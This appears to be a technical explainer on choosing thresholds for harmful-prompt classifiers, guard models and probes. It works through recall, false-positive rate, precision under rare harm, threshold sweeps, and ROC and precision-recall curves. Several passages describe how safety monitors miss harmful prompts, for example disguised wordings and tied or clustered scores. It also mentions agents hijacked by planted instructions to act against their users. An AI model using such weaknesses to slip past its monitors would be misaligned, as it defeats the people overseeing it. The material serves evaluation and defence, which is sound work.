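# Decision thresholds in harmful-prompt classifiers: how recall changes and what makes an operating point stable

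## Scores, thresholds and error rates

A harmful-prompt classifier is a program that estimates whether a user's message to a large language model asks for something harmful. Companies use these classifiers to filter prompts before they reach the model. When the classifier flags a prompt, the service can refuse it or send it to a slower, more careful check. Prompts that aren't flagged go to the model.

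Most of these classifiers give each prompt a *score*, which is higher when the classifier rates the prompt as more likely to be harmful. The classifier flags a prompt when its score is at least a chosen *threshold*, t. Lowering t catches more harmful prompts but also flags more harmless ones. This trade-off depends on the classifier and on the prompts people send, so a threshold that worked well in testing can work badly in use if the prompts are different.

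Two designs are common. A *guard model* is a classifier, often a fine-tuned language model, that takes the text as input. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an early one, built at Meta from a small Llama 2 model and 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. The same model can classify either the user's prompt or the chatbot's reply, depending on the instruction. A *probe* is much smaller and takes as input the chatbot's internal activations, which are the numbers its language model computes while producing an answer.

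*SEALGuard* (2025) describes the simplest arrangement, for prompts in Southeast Asian languages: the guard intercepts each prompt before it reaches the language model and blocks the unsafe ones. Large services use more layers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic in which a probe that needs little computation screens all traffic, and a second stage that needs more computation checks only what the probe flags. A first-stage flag only adds some computing time, so the first threshold can be loose. In one version of the system, about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. A second-stage flag means a refusal, so the team made that threshold far tighter, setting it to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real users' chatbot conversations. The final system flagged 0.05% of Anthropic's own production traffic.

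Choosing a threshold is hard because harmful and harmless prompts often look alike. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes an open-weights guard model, points out that categories such as cyber abuse and self-harm contain legitimate requests as well as harmful ones, so a guard has to tell them apart within a single topic. For example, a nurse's question about overdoses shares most of its vocabulary with a dangerous one. Some harmless prompts therefore get high scores and some harmful prompts get low ones, so any threshold will misclassify a few prompts.

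### From two tokens to a score

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Before each token it computes a number called a *logit* for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard to begin its answer with either "safe" or "unsafe", each of which is a single token for that model, so that the probability of the first token could serve as a score. Later work usually keeps the two relevant logits and drops the rest of the vocabulary. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, write the score as

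p_unsafe = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe))

where z_unsafe and z_safe are the logits of the two words. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(z_unsafe) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_unsafe − z_safe))), so the score depends only on the gap between the two logits. Suppose z_unsafe is 3.1 and z_safe is 1.9. The gap is 1.2 and the score is about 0.77. A threshold on the score is then also a threshold on the gap: t = 0.5 corresponds to a gap of zero, t = 0.9 to a gap of about 2.2, and t = 0.99 to about 4.6. A guard that simply prints whichever of the two words is likelier has a threshold too. It is 0.5, even if nobody chose it.

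The label words vary between guards. In *ShieldGemma*, Google's ShieldGemma Team (2024) trained its models to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a prompt violates a stated policy. Its formula has two extra parameters. The temperature T divides the log-probabilities before the exponential, which stretches or squeezes the scores, and the constant α pulls them towards one half. The team used T = 1 and α = 0 in its reported tests, which reduces the formula to the one above.

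Dropping the rest of the vocabulary hides how much probability the model gave to words other than the two labels. If a model gives 60% of its probability to "unsafe" and 30% to "safe", the score is 0.67. If it gives them 2% and 1%, and the other 97% goes to words that don't answer the question, the score is also 0.67. The formula also needs each label to be a single token, which depends on how the model splits up text. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) reports checking this for every model it covers and keeping the full-vocabulary probabilities as a control.

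A score is calibrated if it matches a real frequency, so that 80% of prompts scored 0.8 are harmful. The formula gives a number between 0 and 1 but doesn't ensure that the number is calibrated. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models and found them generally overconfident. For several of them, most predictions on one test set had a confidence between 90% and 100%, more than their accuracy justified. A threshold can still work on uncalibrated scores as long as harmful prompts tend to score higher than benign ones.

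### Counting the errors

Take 20 prompts, half of them harmful, and suppose that a classifier gives them these scores:

- Harmful: 0.98, 0.95, 0.91, 0.84, 0.72, 0.61, 0.45, 0.30, 0.12, 0.04
- Benign: 0.80, 0.55, 0.35, 0.20, 0.10, 0.08, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01

The classifier is decent but far from perfect. One benign prompt scores higher than six of the harmful ones, and one harmful prompt, at 0.04, looks almost entirely innocent. With the threshold at 0.5, every prompt falls into one of four cells:

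| | Flagged (score at least 0.5) | Passed (score below 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 6 true positives (TP) | 4 false negatives (FN) |
| Benign | 2 false positives (FP) | 8 true negatives (TN) |

The rates that matter for choosing a threshold all come from these four counts.

- *Recall*, or the true-positive rate (TPR), is the share of harmful prompts that the classifier flags: TP / (TP + FN) = 6/10 = 0.60.
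- The *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of benign prompts that it flags: FP / (FP + TN) = 2/10 = 0.20.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful: TP / (TP + FP) = 6/8 = 0.75.
- *Prevalence* is the share of all prompts that are harmful: (TP + FN) / 20 = 0.50. It describes the prompts, and the classifier has no influence on it.

The false positive rate (FPR) and precision are easy to confuse because both depend on how many benign prompts the classifier wrongly flags. FPR is the share of all benign prompts that are flagged, so at an FPR of 0.20, a user's harmless question has a 20% chance of being flagged. Precision is calculated over flagged prompts only, and a value of 0.75 means that 75% of the flagged prompts a reviewer sees are harmful.

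An *operating point* is the recall and false-positive rate (FPR) that a classifier has at one threshold on one population of prompts. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) defines it this way for probes. The *Precision-Recall* documentation page for scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, instead uses the term for a pair of recall and precision. Recall and FPR are more convenient for a filter, since neither changes merely because harmful prompts become rarer.

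An operator can change the threshold without retraining the classifier. *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) describes a guard platform with preset thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) describes a guard for Bangla prompts with two profiles, one with a threshold of 0.43 for the research experiments and one with a threshold of 0.35 for higher-recall deployments. An operator can't tell from the threshold alone what share of harmful prompts the guard will catch, because that also depends on the scores the guard gives to the particular prompts it receives.

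The same threshold can produce very different false-positive rates on different prompts. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), the researchers set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged as many plainly worded harmless prompts as the language model itself refused, typically about 1%. With the same thresholds, Llama Guard 3, a later version of Meta's guard, flagged 37% of harmless prompts in a disguised wording, and a probe flagged 35%. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, make the general point that an operating point is specific to the prompts used to set it. Shire and Kim found that replacing the language model underneath a probe can move the operating point even when the prompts stay the same.

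### What rare harm does to precision

Half of the prompts in the example are harmful. The share in real traffic is much lower, although good figures are scarce. *ShareChat* (2025), a dataset of public chatbot conversations, reports toxic user content in 6.8% to 9.7% of conversations, depending on the detector. Toxic content there includes mere rudeness, so these figures don't measure the share of users who ask for help with something harmful. Requests involving the most serious kinds of harm are presumably much rarer.

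If prevalence is 1% and recall and FPR stay at 0.60 and 0.20, then 100 of every 10,000 prompts are harmful and the classifier flags 60 of them. It also flags 1,980 of the 9,900 benign prompts. Precision is 60 out of 2,040, or about 3%. A reviewer of the flagged prompts would read about 33 benign ones for every harmful one.

| Prevalence | Harmful prompts flagged, per 10,000 prompts | Benign prompts flagged, per 10,000 prompts | Precision |
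|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,000 | 1,000 | 75% |
| 10% | 600 | 1,800 | 25% |
| 1% | 60 | 1,980 | 2.9% |
| 0.1% | 6 | 1,998 | 0.3% |

Nothing about the classifier changes from row to row. Recall looks only at harmful prompts, so adding more benign ones can't affect it, and FPR looks only at benign prompts. Precision counts flagged prompts from both groups together and so depends on how large the groups are. With π for prevalence, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, give the relation as

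precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

The same relation is easier to use as odds. The odds that a flagged prompt is harmful equal the odds that any prompt is harmful, π / (1 − π), multiplied by TPR / FPR. In the example, TPR / FPR is 3. Even odds become 3 to 1, which gives the 75% precision, and odds of 1 to 99 become 3 to 99, which gives the 3% precision. At 1% prevalence and the same recall of 0.60, the FPR would have to fall from 20% to about 0.6% for half of the flags to be right.

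When prevalence drops tenfold, the false-positive rate must also drop roughly tenfold to keep precision the same. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) illustrates this in a table with a hypothetical defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly intervenes in 1% of benign interactions. Its precision is 47.6% when 1% of interactions are attacks. When 0.1% are attacks, the false-positive rate must fall to 0.1% to reach almost the same precision, 47.4%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied the same argument to software that monitors computer networks for break-ins, and concluded that the false-positive rate is the limiting factor for such a system.

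Evaluations often don't show how low a detector's precision is when attacks are rare, because their test sets contain so many attacks. Abbasi and colleagues looked at eleven evaluations of detectors for AI agents hijacked by planted instructions to act against their users. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share. AUROC measures how well a detector's scores rank attacks above benign cases, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One of their own detectors had an AUROC of 0.879, but at an attack rate of 2% its precision was 0.076, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one.

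The calculation assumes that only the sizes of the two groups change, not the kinds of prompts in them. If the benign prompts also become harder to classify, the FPR changes and the formula must use the new value. In the same experiment, changing only the share of difficult benign cases moved precision between 0.039 and 0.117 while the attack rate stayed at 2%. To predict precision, an operator therefore needs an estimate of prevalence and an FPR measured on benign prompts like those the service receives.

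### What moving the threshold can and cannot do

Raising t can never raise recall or the false-positive rate (FPR). Any prompt flagged at the higher threshold was also flagged at the lower one, so raising t can only remove prompts from the flagged set, and TP and FP can only fall or stay the same. The denominators of recall and FPR are the total numbers of harmful and benign prompts, which don't depend on t.

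Precision can rise or fall as the threshold t increases, because both TP and the number of flagged prompts, its denominator, can shrink. Wang and Li write that higher thresholds increase precision, which is fair as a tendency. Removing a benign prompt from the flagged set raises precision, and removing a harmful one lowers it unless every flagged prompt was already harmful. In the example, raising t from 0.5 to 0.6 removes the benign prompt at 0.55 and raises precision from 6/8 (0.75) to 6/7 (0.86). Raising t again to 0.7 removes the harmful prompt at 0.61 and lowers precision to 5/6 (0.83).

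On these 20 prompts, raising the threshold can sometimes improve precision without lowering recall. Raising t from 0.75 to 0.82 removes only the benign prompt scored 0.80 from the flagged set, so precision goes from 0.80 to 1.00 while recall stays at 0.40. Above 0.98 the classifier flags nothing, so precision is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

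## Sweeping the threshold and plotting the curves

The counts at t = 0.5 describe one setting of the classifier. A *threshold sweep* computes the error rates at every threshold that changes a decision, so the operator can choose from all the settings.

The list is short because most thresholds give the same result as others nearby. In the 20-prompt example, no score lies between 0.84 and 0.91, so the classifier flags the same three prompts at every t above 0.84 and up to 0.91. The sweep therefore needs only the scores that occur in the data and one threshold above the highest score, where the classifier flags nothing. With 20 distinct scores, that gives 21 operating points.

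### The algorithm

The evaluator runs the classifier once on a labelled set, stores the scores and sorts the prompts from highest score to lowest. The sweep starts with t at infinity and an empty flagged set. Each step lowers t to the next distinct score, adds the prompts with that score to the flagged set, then updates and records the two running counts. The sweep ends at the lowest score, where the classifier flags every prompt.

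```
sort the (score, label) pairs by score, highest first
TP = 0; FP = 0
record (infinity, TP, FP)
i = 1
while i <= n:
    t = score[i]
    while i <= n and score[i] == t:
        if label[i] is harmful: TP = TP + 1
        else:                   FP = FP + 1
        i = i + 1
    record (t, TP, FP)
```

Recall is TP divided by the number of harmful prompts, and the FPR is FP divided by the number of benign prompts. Sorting n prompts takes time proportional to n log n, and the loop visits each prompt once. For a million prompts, that is roughly 20 million steps, compared with a trillion if the program recounted all the prompts at every threshold. Running the guard model on the prompts takes far more compute than the sweep.

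The inner loop handles tied scores. If a harmful and a benign prompt both score 0.99, no threshold can flag one and pass the other, so they have to enter the flagged set together. A program that adds them one at a time records an operating point that no threshold can produce, and that point depends on the order of the prompts in the file. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024) found this fault in one of the ten software tools they examined in *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*.

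Libraries also differ in how they treat a score equal to the threshold, which matters when many prompts have the same score. scikit-learn counts a prompt as positive when its score is at least t, the rule used here. The worked example in the documentation of TensorFlow's *tf.keras.metrics.AUC* treats a score of exactly 0.5 as negative at t = 0.5. By default, scikit-learn's *roc_curve* also leaves out thresholds whose points lie on a straight line between their neighbours. In this report's example, it would drop 0.95 and 0.91. This doesn't change the plotted curve, but setting `drop_intermediate=False` keeps those thresholds available for anyone choosing one from the output.

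This is the full sweep of the 20 prompts. The last column, F1, combines precision and recall and is defined at the end of this section.

| t | Prompt added | TP | FP | Recall | FPR | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| infinity | none | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | undefined | 0.00 |
| 0.98 | harmful | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| 0.95 | harmful | 2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
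| 0.91 | harmful | 3 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| 0.84 | harmful | 4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| 0.80 | benign | 4 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 0.72 | harmful | 5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| 0.61 | harmful | 6 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| 0.55 | benign | 6 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 0.45 | harmful | 7 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| 0.35 | benign | 7 | 3 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
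| 0.30 | harmful | 8 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| 0.20 | benign | 8 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 0.12 | harmful | 9 | 4 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 0.10 | benign | 9 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| 0.08 | benign | 9 | 6 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| 0.05 | benign | 9 | 7 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| 0.04 | harmful | 10 | 7 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| 0.03 | benign | 10 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
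| 0.02 | benign | 10 | 9 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| 0.01 | benign | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The setting t = 0.5 has no row of its own because no prompt scores exactly 0.5. Its counts are those at 0.55.

### Three plots of the same table

The most direct plot puts t on the horizontal axis and recall, precision and FPR on the vertical axis. As t rises, recall and FPR fall in steps, while precision moves up and down. The plot shows how much a small change in t affects recall. Raising t from 0.90 to 0.96 cuts recall from 0.30 to 0.10, but raising it from 0.46 to 0.61 leaves recall at 0.60.

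*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), which tests detectors of jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's refusals), includes a plot of this kind for the false-positive rate and the share of jailbreaks missed. Scikit-learn 1.9 makes such plots easy to draw with a new function, *metric_at_thresholds*, which computes any chosen metric at each observed score. The release notes use it to plot accuracy and F1 against the threshold. The plot is less useful for comparing two classifiers, since a score of 0.5 from one may not mean the same as 0.5 from the other.

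The *precision-recall curve* plots precision against recall, without showing t. It suits a team that reviews flagged prompts by hand. But precision depends on prevalence, so a curve drawn from a test set that is half harmful greatly overstates precision on traffic that is 1% harmful. The left end of the curve is also unreliable, because precision there depends on only a few flagged prompts, and one benign prompt with a very high score can lower it sharply. Many plots begin at recall 0 and precision 1, but this point isn't a measurement. According to the documentation of scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.precision_recall_curve*, it has no corresponding threshold and is included so that the graph starts on the vertical axis.

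The *ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve* plots recall against the false-positive rate. It starts at (0, 0), where the classifier flags nothing, and ends at (1, 1), where it flags everything. As t falls, the curve moves up one step for each harmful prompt newly flagged and right one step for each benign prompt. Tied prompts are flagged together, so a tie that includes both kinds moves the curve diagonally. Random scores would give, on average, a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Changing the prevalence of harmful prompts does not move the curve, provided that the prompts within the harmful and benign groups stay the same.

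On an ordinary ROC plot, the settings a filter could use are squeezed against the left edge, where false-positive rates (FPRs) from 0 to 1% take up a hundredth of the width. In *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), most of the older detectors tested had very low recall at an FPR of 1%, often close to zero, because many jailbreaks scored about the same as safe inputs. A reader could easily miss such low recall on a linear FPR axis.

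A logarithmic FPR axis gives the range from 0.1% to 1% the same width as the range from 10% to 100%. *JailbreaksOverTime* measures recall at rates such as 0.1%, because benign prompts greatly outnumber jailbreak attempts. But a logarithmic axis can't show an FPR of zero, so the points for the first four harmful prompts in the example would not appear. The lowest FPR it can show corresponds to one false positive, so a plot that reaches 0.1% needs at least 1,000 benign prompts, and many more for the points there to be reliable.

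Comparing guards at the same low FPR can reveal a large gap. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) sweeps the threshold of a guard before and after fine-tuning and measures recall on 105 requests that the monitored model had answered. Over six settings, recall rose from 0.00 to 0.68 for the original guard and from 0.47 to 0.98 for one of the fine-tuned versions. The original needed an FPR of 5% to 10% to reach the recall that the fine-tuned versions had at 1%.

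The precision-recall curve and the ROC curve contain the same information about a given test set. *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (Davis and Goadrich, 2006) proves that each point on one curve corresponds to exactly one point on the other, as long as recall isn't zero. It also proves that if one classifier's curve is nowhere below another's on one plot, the same is true on the other plot.

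Neither curve shows the threshold. Both depend only on the order of the scores, so any change to the scores that preserves their order leaves the curves the same. Suppose an update to the classifier replaced every score in the example with its cube. The curves would not change, but a prompt would now need an old score of about 0.79 to reach 0.5, so an operator who left t at 0.5 would see recall fall from 0.60 to 0.40. To reveal such a drop, an evaluation would also need to show the rates against t, or at least mark some thresholds along the curves.

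### Areas under the curves

*AUROC*, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with a tie counting as half. The example has 10 × 10 = 100 such pairs. The four highest-scoring harmful prompts each outscore all ten benign ones, which makes 40 pairs. The other six outscore 9, 9, 8, 7, 6 and 3 benign prompts, which adds 42 and gives an AUROC of 82/100 = 0.82. Adding up the area under the steps of the curve gives the same number.

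*AUPRC* is the area under the precision-recall curve. A common way to compute it, called average precision, sums the precision at each threshold, weighted by the increase in recall since the previous threshold. In the example, each harmful prompt adds 0.1 to recall, so the average precision is 0.85, the mean of the precision values in the ten rows where a harmful prompt enters. Random scores would give an AUROC of about 0.5 on any large test set, but their AUPRC would be close to the prevalence.

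AUPRC values are therefore comparable only at the same prevalence. If the evaluator replaced each benign prompt in the example with 99 copies of itself, prevalence would drop to 1%. The AUROC would still be 0.82, but average precision would fall from 0.85 to 0.42.

AUROC and AUPRC can rank classifiers in opposite orders. Davis and Goadrich constructed a case with 20 positive and 2,000 negative examples, in which one classifier had an AUROC of 0.813 and an AUPRC of 0.514, and the other had an AUROC of 0.875 and an AUPRC of 0.038. The first classifier put more than half of the positives at the very top of its ranking, so it would be a much better choice for a filter that must raise few false alarms, despite its lower AUROC.

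*Partial AUROC* is meant to fix this by measuring the area only up to a chosen FPR. In the example, the area up to an FPR of 0.2 is 0.10, and dividing by the width of that range, 0.2, gives an average recall of 0.50. But when two ROC curves cross, one classifier can score higher with a limit of 1% and the other with a limit of 5%.

Recall at a few stated false-positive rates is easier to interpret than any of these areas. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), an evaluation of detectors for malicious instructions hidden in a model's input, reports both areas along with recall at rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. This is good practice because the areas describe the ranking as a whole, while the recall figures describe performance at settings someone might use.

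### Why straight lines are wrong on a precision-recall curve

A sweep produces separate points, and software usually joins them. A straight line between two points is valid on a ROC plot because both rates have fixed denominators, the total number of harmful prompts and the total number of benign ones. An operator who tossed a coin for each prompt to choose between the two thresholds would therefore get, on average, the point halfway between them. Precision divides by the number of flagged prompts, which changes between the two points, so precision follows a curve.

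Davis and Goadrich give the correct method, which is to interpolate the counts and then compute precision from them. Let A and B be two neighbouring points and let s = (FP_B − FP_A) / (TP_B − TP_A), the number of extra false positives for each extra true positive. After x more true positives,

precision = (TP_A + x) / (TP_A + x + FP_A + s·x)

The example has 20 positives and 2,000 negatives. Point A has 5 true positives and 5 false positives, and point B has 10 true positives and 30 false positives. Moving from A to B therefore adds 25 false positives for 5 more true positives, so s = 5.

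| Recall | Correct precision | Precision on a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (A) | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.30 | 0.375 | 0.450 |
| 0.35 | 0.318 | 0.400 |
| 0.40 | 0.286 | 0.350 |
| 0.45 | 0.265 | 0.300 |
| 0.50 (B) | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The straight line is too high everywhere between A and B. The exact formula in TensorFlow's documentation gives an area of 0.080 under the correct curve for this stretch, compared with 0.094 under the straight line. The error is larger when the points are farther apart. In Davis and Goadrich's extreme case, with 433 positives and 56,164 negatives, a single measured point at recall 0.02 and precision 1 gives an AUPRC of 0.031 with correct interpolation and 0.50 with straight lines.

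Joining the points with straight lines overstates the area most for a guard that gives many prompts the same score, because its points are widely spaced. For example, a guard that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe" and makes the same decisions as the example classifier at t = 0.5 has an average precision of 0.65. The area under straight lines drawn from (0, 1) through its one real operating point to the end of the curve is 0.78.

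Chen and colleagues found discrepancies of this size when they gave the output of one cell-type classifier, which also produced only a yes or a no, to ten common tools. The tools returned six different AUPRC values between 0.416 and 0.684. Linear interpolation generally gave the highest values and average precision the lowest. They estimated that more than 3,000 published studies had used these tools. They advise reporting the tool, its version and its method with any AUPRC, and comparing AUPRCs from two guard papers that omit these details would be unwise.

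### Choosing which thresholds to compute

Many evaluations skip the full sweep and compute the rates on an even grid, such as 0, 0.05, 0.10, ..., 1. On the 20 prompts, this misses a better threshold even though the scores are fairly well spread out. The grid goes from 0.85, with recall 0.30 and no false positives, to 0.80, with recall 0.40 and one false positive. Between them is t = 0.84, which has recall 0.40 and no false positives.

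The loss is much worse when scores bunch near 0 or 1, as the scores of overconfident guards do. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a fast guard that classifies prompts from embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing a text's meaning. On 2,000 benign prompts, its median score was 0.0003, the 99th percentile was 0.0087 and the maximum was 0.027. On a grid with steps of 0.05, the two lowest thresholds are t = 0, which flags every prompt, and t = 0.05, which flags none of the benign ones. An FPR of 1% requires a threshold near 0.0087, which falls between them. The grid also skips t = 0.03, which flags none of the 2,000 benign prompts either and can catch harmful prompts that score between 0.03 and 0.05.

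Making the grid finer gives only limited improvement. TensorFlow defaults to 200 evenly spaced thresholds, about 0.005 apart, and only five nonzero thresholds fall within the range of those benign scores. Its documentation warns that the computed area may be inaccurate unless the scores are spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1.

It is usually best to use the observed scores themselves as thresholds. Lightning AI's *Precision Recall Curve*, part of the TorchMetrics documentation, describes this as the most accurate option but the most memory-intensive, because it requires keeping every score, whereas a grid needs only a fixed set of counters. The extra memory hardly matters for a labelled test set, since a million scores at four bytes each take up 4 megabytes.

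When traffic is continuous and storing every score may be impractical, quantiles of the benign scores work well as thresholds. The 90th, 99th and 99.9th percentiles give false-positive rates of about 10%, 1% and 0.1%, which are evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis. The evaluator can estimate these percentiles from a sample and pass them to TensorFlow or TorchMetrics, which both accept a custom list of thresholds.

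Another option is a grid evenly spaced in logits. For a typical guard model, ln(p / (1 − p)) turns a score p back into the gap between the "unsafe" and "safe" logits. The Reflex-Guard figures of 0.0003, 0.0087 and 0.027 become −8.1, −4.7 and −3.6, so a grid with steps of 0.5 separates them. Working with the logits from the start also avoids rounding scores. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format often used to run language models, any score above about 0.998 rounds to exactly 1, so prompts with different logits become tied. However, when TorchMetrics receives values outside the range from 0 to 1, it treats them as logits and by default converts them back to probabilities before applying its grid.

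None of these choices can separate prompts to which the guard gives identical logits. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), one guard had 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1, so no grid could give its operator many settings.

### F1 along the sweep

*F1* is a single number that combines precision and recall. It is their harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either of the two is low:

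F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

At t = 0.5 the example has 6 true positives, 2 false positives and 4 false negatives, so F1 is 12/18, or 0.67. The highest F1 in the sweep is 18/23, or 0.78, at t = 0.12. The grid with steps of 0.05 doesn't include that threshold, so its highest F1 is 0.76, at t = 0.25 and t = 0.30.

Evaluators often use F1 to pick a threshold, as *Reflex-Guard* does. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages and cultures, plots the performance of three guards against the threshold. For ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B, F1 peaked at a threshold of around 0.1 and declined above that. The paper concludes that the customary 0.5 is often a poor choice and can make a guard look worse than it is. This is good evidence against treating 0.5 as neutral, but weaker evidence for setting t to 0.1 in a live service,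 because F1 has some peculiar properties.

The F1 formula leaves out true negatives, the harmless prompts that pass. In the example, the threshold with the highest F1, 0.12, flags 4 of the 10 benign prompts. A rule that flags everything has an F1 of 0.67, the same as the classifier at t = 0.5. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* uses macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and benign classes. On the 20 prompts, macro-F1 is highest at thresholds of 0.45 and 0.30, where it is 0.75.

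F1 also changes with prevalence, because precision does. If harmful prompts made up 1% of traffic and each threshold kept its recall and FPR, precision at t = 0.12 would be about 2% and F1 would drop from 0.78 to 0.04. The highest F1 would then be 0.57, at t = 0.84, where the classifier flags none of the ten benign prompts. But ten benign prompts are too few to distinguish an FPR of zero from one of 2%, and at an FPR of 2% the F1 at t = 0.84 would be about 0.24.

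## Why recall falls slowly or suddenly

How fast recall falls as the threshold rises depends on how many harmful prompts score just above it. In the 20-prompt example, recall drops steeply between 0.90 and 0.96 because two of the ten harmful scores lie there, and stays level between 0.46 and 0.60 because none do.

### The slope of recall

For a large population of prompts, let f₁ be the density of the harmful prompts' scores, so that the area under f₁ between two scores is the share of harmful prompts that fall between them. (f₁ is unrelated to the F1 score.) Let f₀ be the density of the benign prompts' scores. Recall at threshold t is the area under f₁ to the right of t, and the FPR is the area under f₀ to the right of t.

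A small rise in the threshold, dt, cuts a thin strip from each area. The strip has width dt, and its height is the density at t, so

change in recall = −f₁(t) × dt

change in FPR = −f₀(t) × dt

As the threshold rises, recall falls quickly where many harmful prompts score near the threshold and slowly where few do. *On the choice of using raw or demographically-corrected scores* (2026) states that the slope of the ROC curve at a given FPR is the *likelihood ratio* at the threshold t that produces that FPR. This ratio, f₁(t) / f₀(t), is how many times more common a score of t is among harmful prompts than among benign ones. If the slope is 14, an operator who lowers the FPR by a tenth of a percentage point loses about 1.4 points of recall.

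A finite test set has no smooth density, and recall falls in steps of one harmful prompt. An evaluator can estimate f₁ near t by counting the harmful prompts in a short range above t, then dividing by the total number of harmful prompts and by the width of the range. For the range from 0.90 to 0.96 in the example, the estimate is 2 / (10 × 0.06), or about 3.3, so recall falls by roughly 3.3 percentage points for each 0.01 rise in t. With so few prompts, the estimate is very rough. A narrower range would make it noisier, and a wider one could hide a steep drop.

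Because error rates change in steps, linear interpolation between thresholds can also give wrong values. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) re-examines 21 classifiers that check AI agents by comparing texts. Their published code interpolated the error rates whenever the requested threshold wasn't in the list. One classifier makes a single yes-or-no cut on a measure of word overlap, so it has only two possible scores. Interpolation spread one large jump in FPR evenly over the thresholds between those scores, which gave an FPR of 50% at t = 0.5. Counting the decisions directly gave 23 false positives in 1,500, or 1.5%.

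### Two classifiers with Gaussian scores

Suppose that benign scores have a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and harmful scores have one with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. These scores aren't probabilities, but they could be gaps between a guard model's two logits. Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, give general formulas for normal scores, which here reduce to

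AUROC = Φ(2 / √2) = 0.92

recall = Φ(2 + Φ⁻¹(FPR))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. For an FPR of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so recall is Φ(−0.33), or 0.37.

| FPR | t | Recall | f₁(t) | f₀(t) | Slope of ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 1.8 |
| 5% | 1.64 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 3.6 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.027 | 14 |
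| 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.0034 | 65 |

This classifier has an AUROC of 0.92 but misses 63% of harmful prompts at an FPR of 1%. Raising the threshold t by 0.1 lowers recall by a little under 4 points at an FPR of either 5% or 1%, because the density f₁ is almost the same at both. But the ROC curve is four times as steep at 1% as at 5%, because few benign prompts score that high and the same rise in t removes fewer false positives. Cutting the FPR from 1% to 0.5% lowers recall from 0.37 to 0.28, while cutting it from 10% to 9.5% lowers recall by only about one point.

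If both means stay the same but the standard deviation of the harmful scores shrinks to 0.25, those scores cluster around 2 and the AUROC rises to 0.97. Recall at an FPR of 5% also rises, from 0.64 to 0.92, but recall at 1% falls from 0.37 to 0.10. The thresholds for those two rates are 1.64 and 2.33. Most harmful scores fall between them, so a small increase in the threshold from one to the other misses most of the harmful prompts. Real detectors can behave this way. Tehabsim and colleagues measured recall of 0.114 on one attack family at an FPR of 5.4%, and 1.000 at 7.6%.

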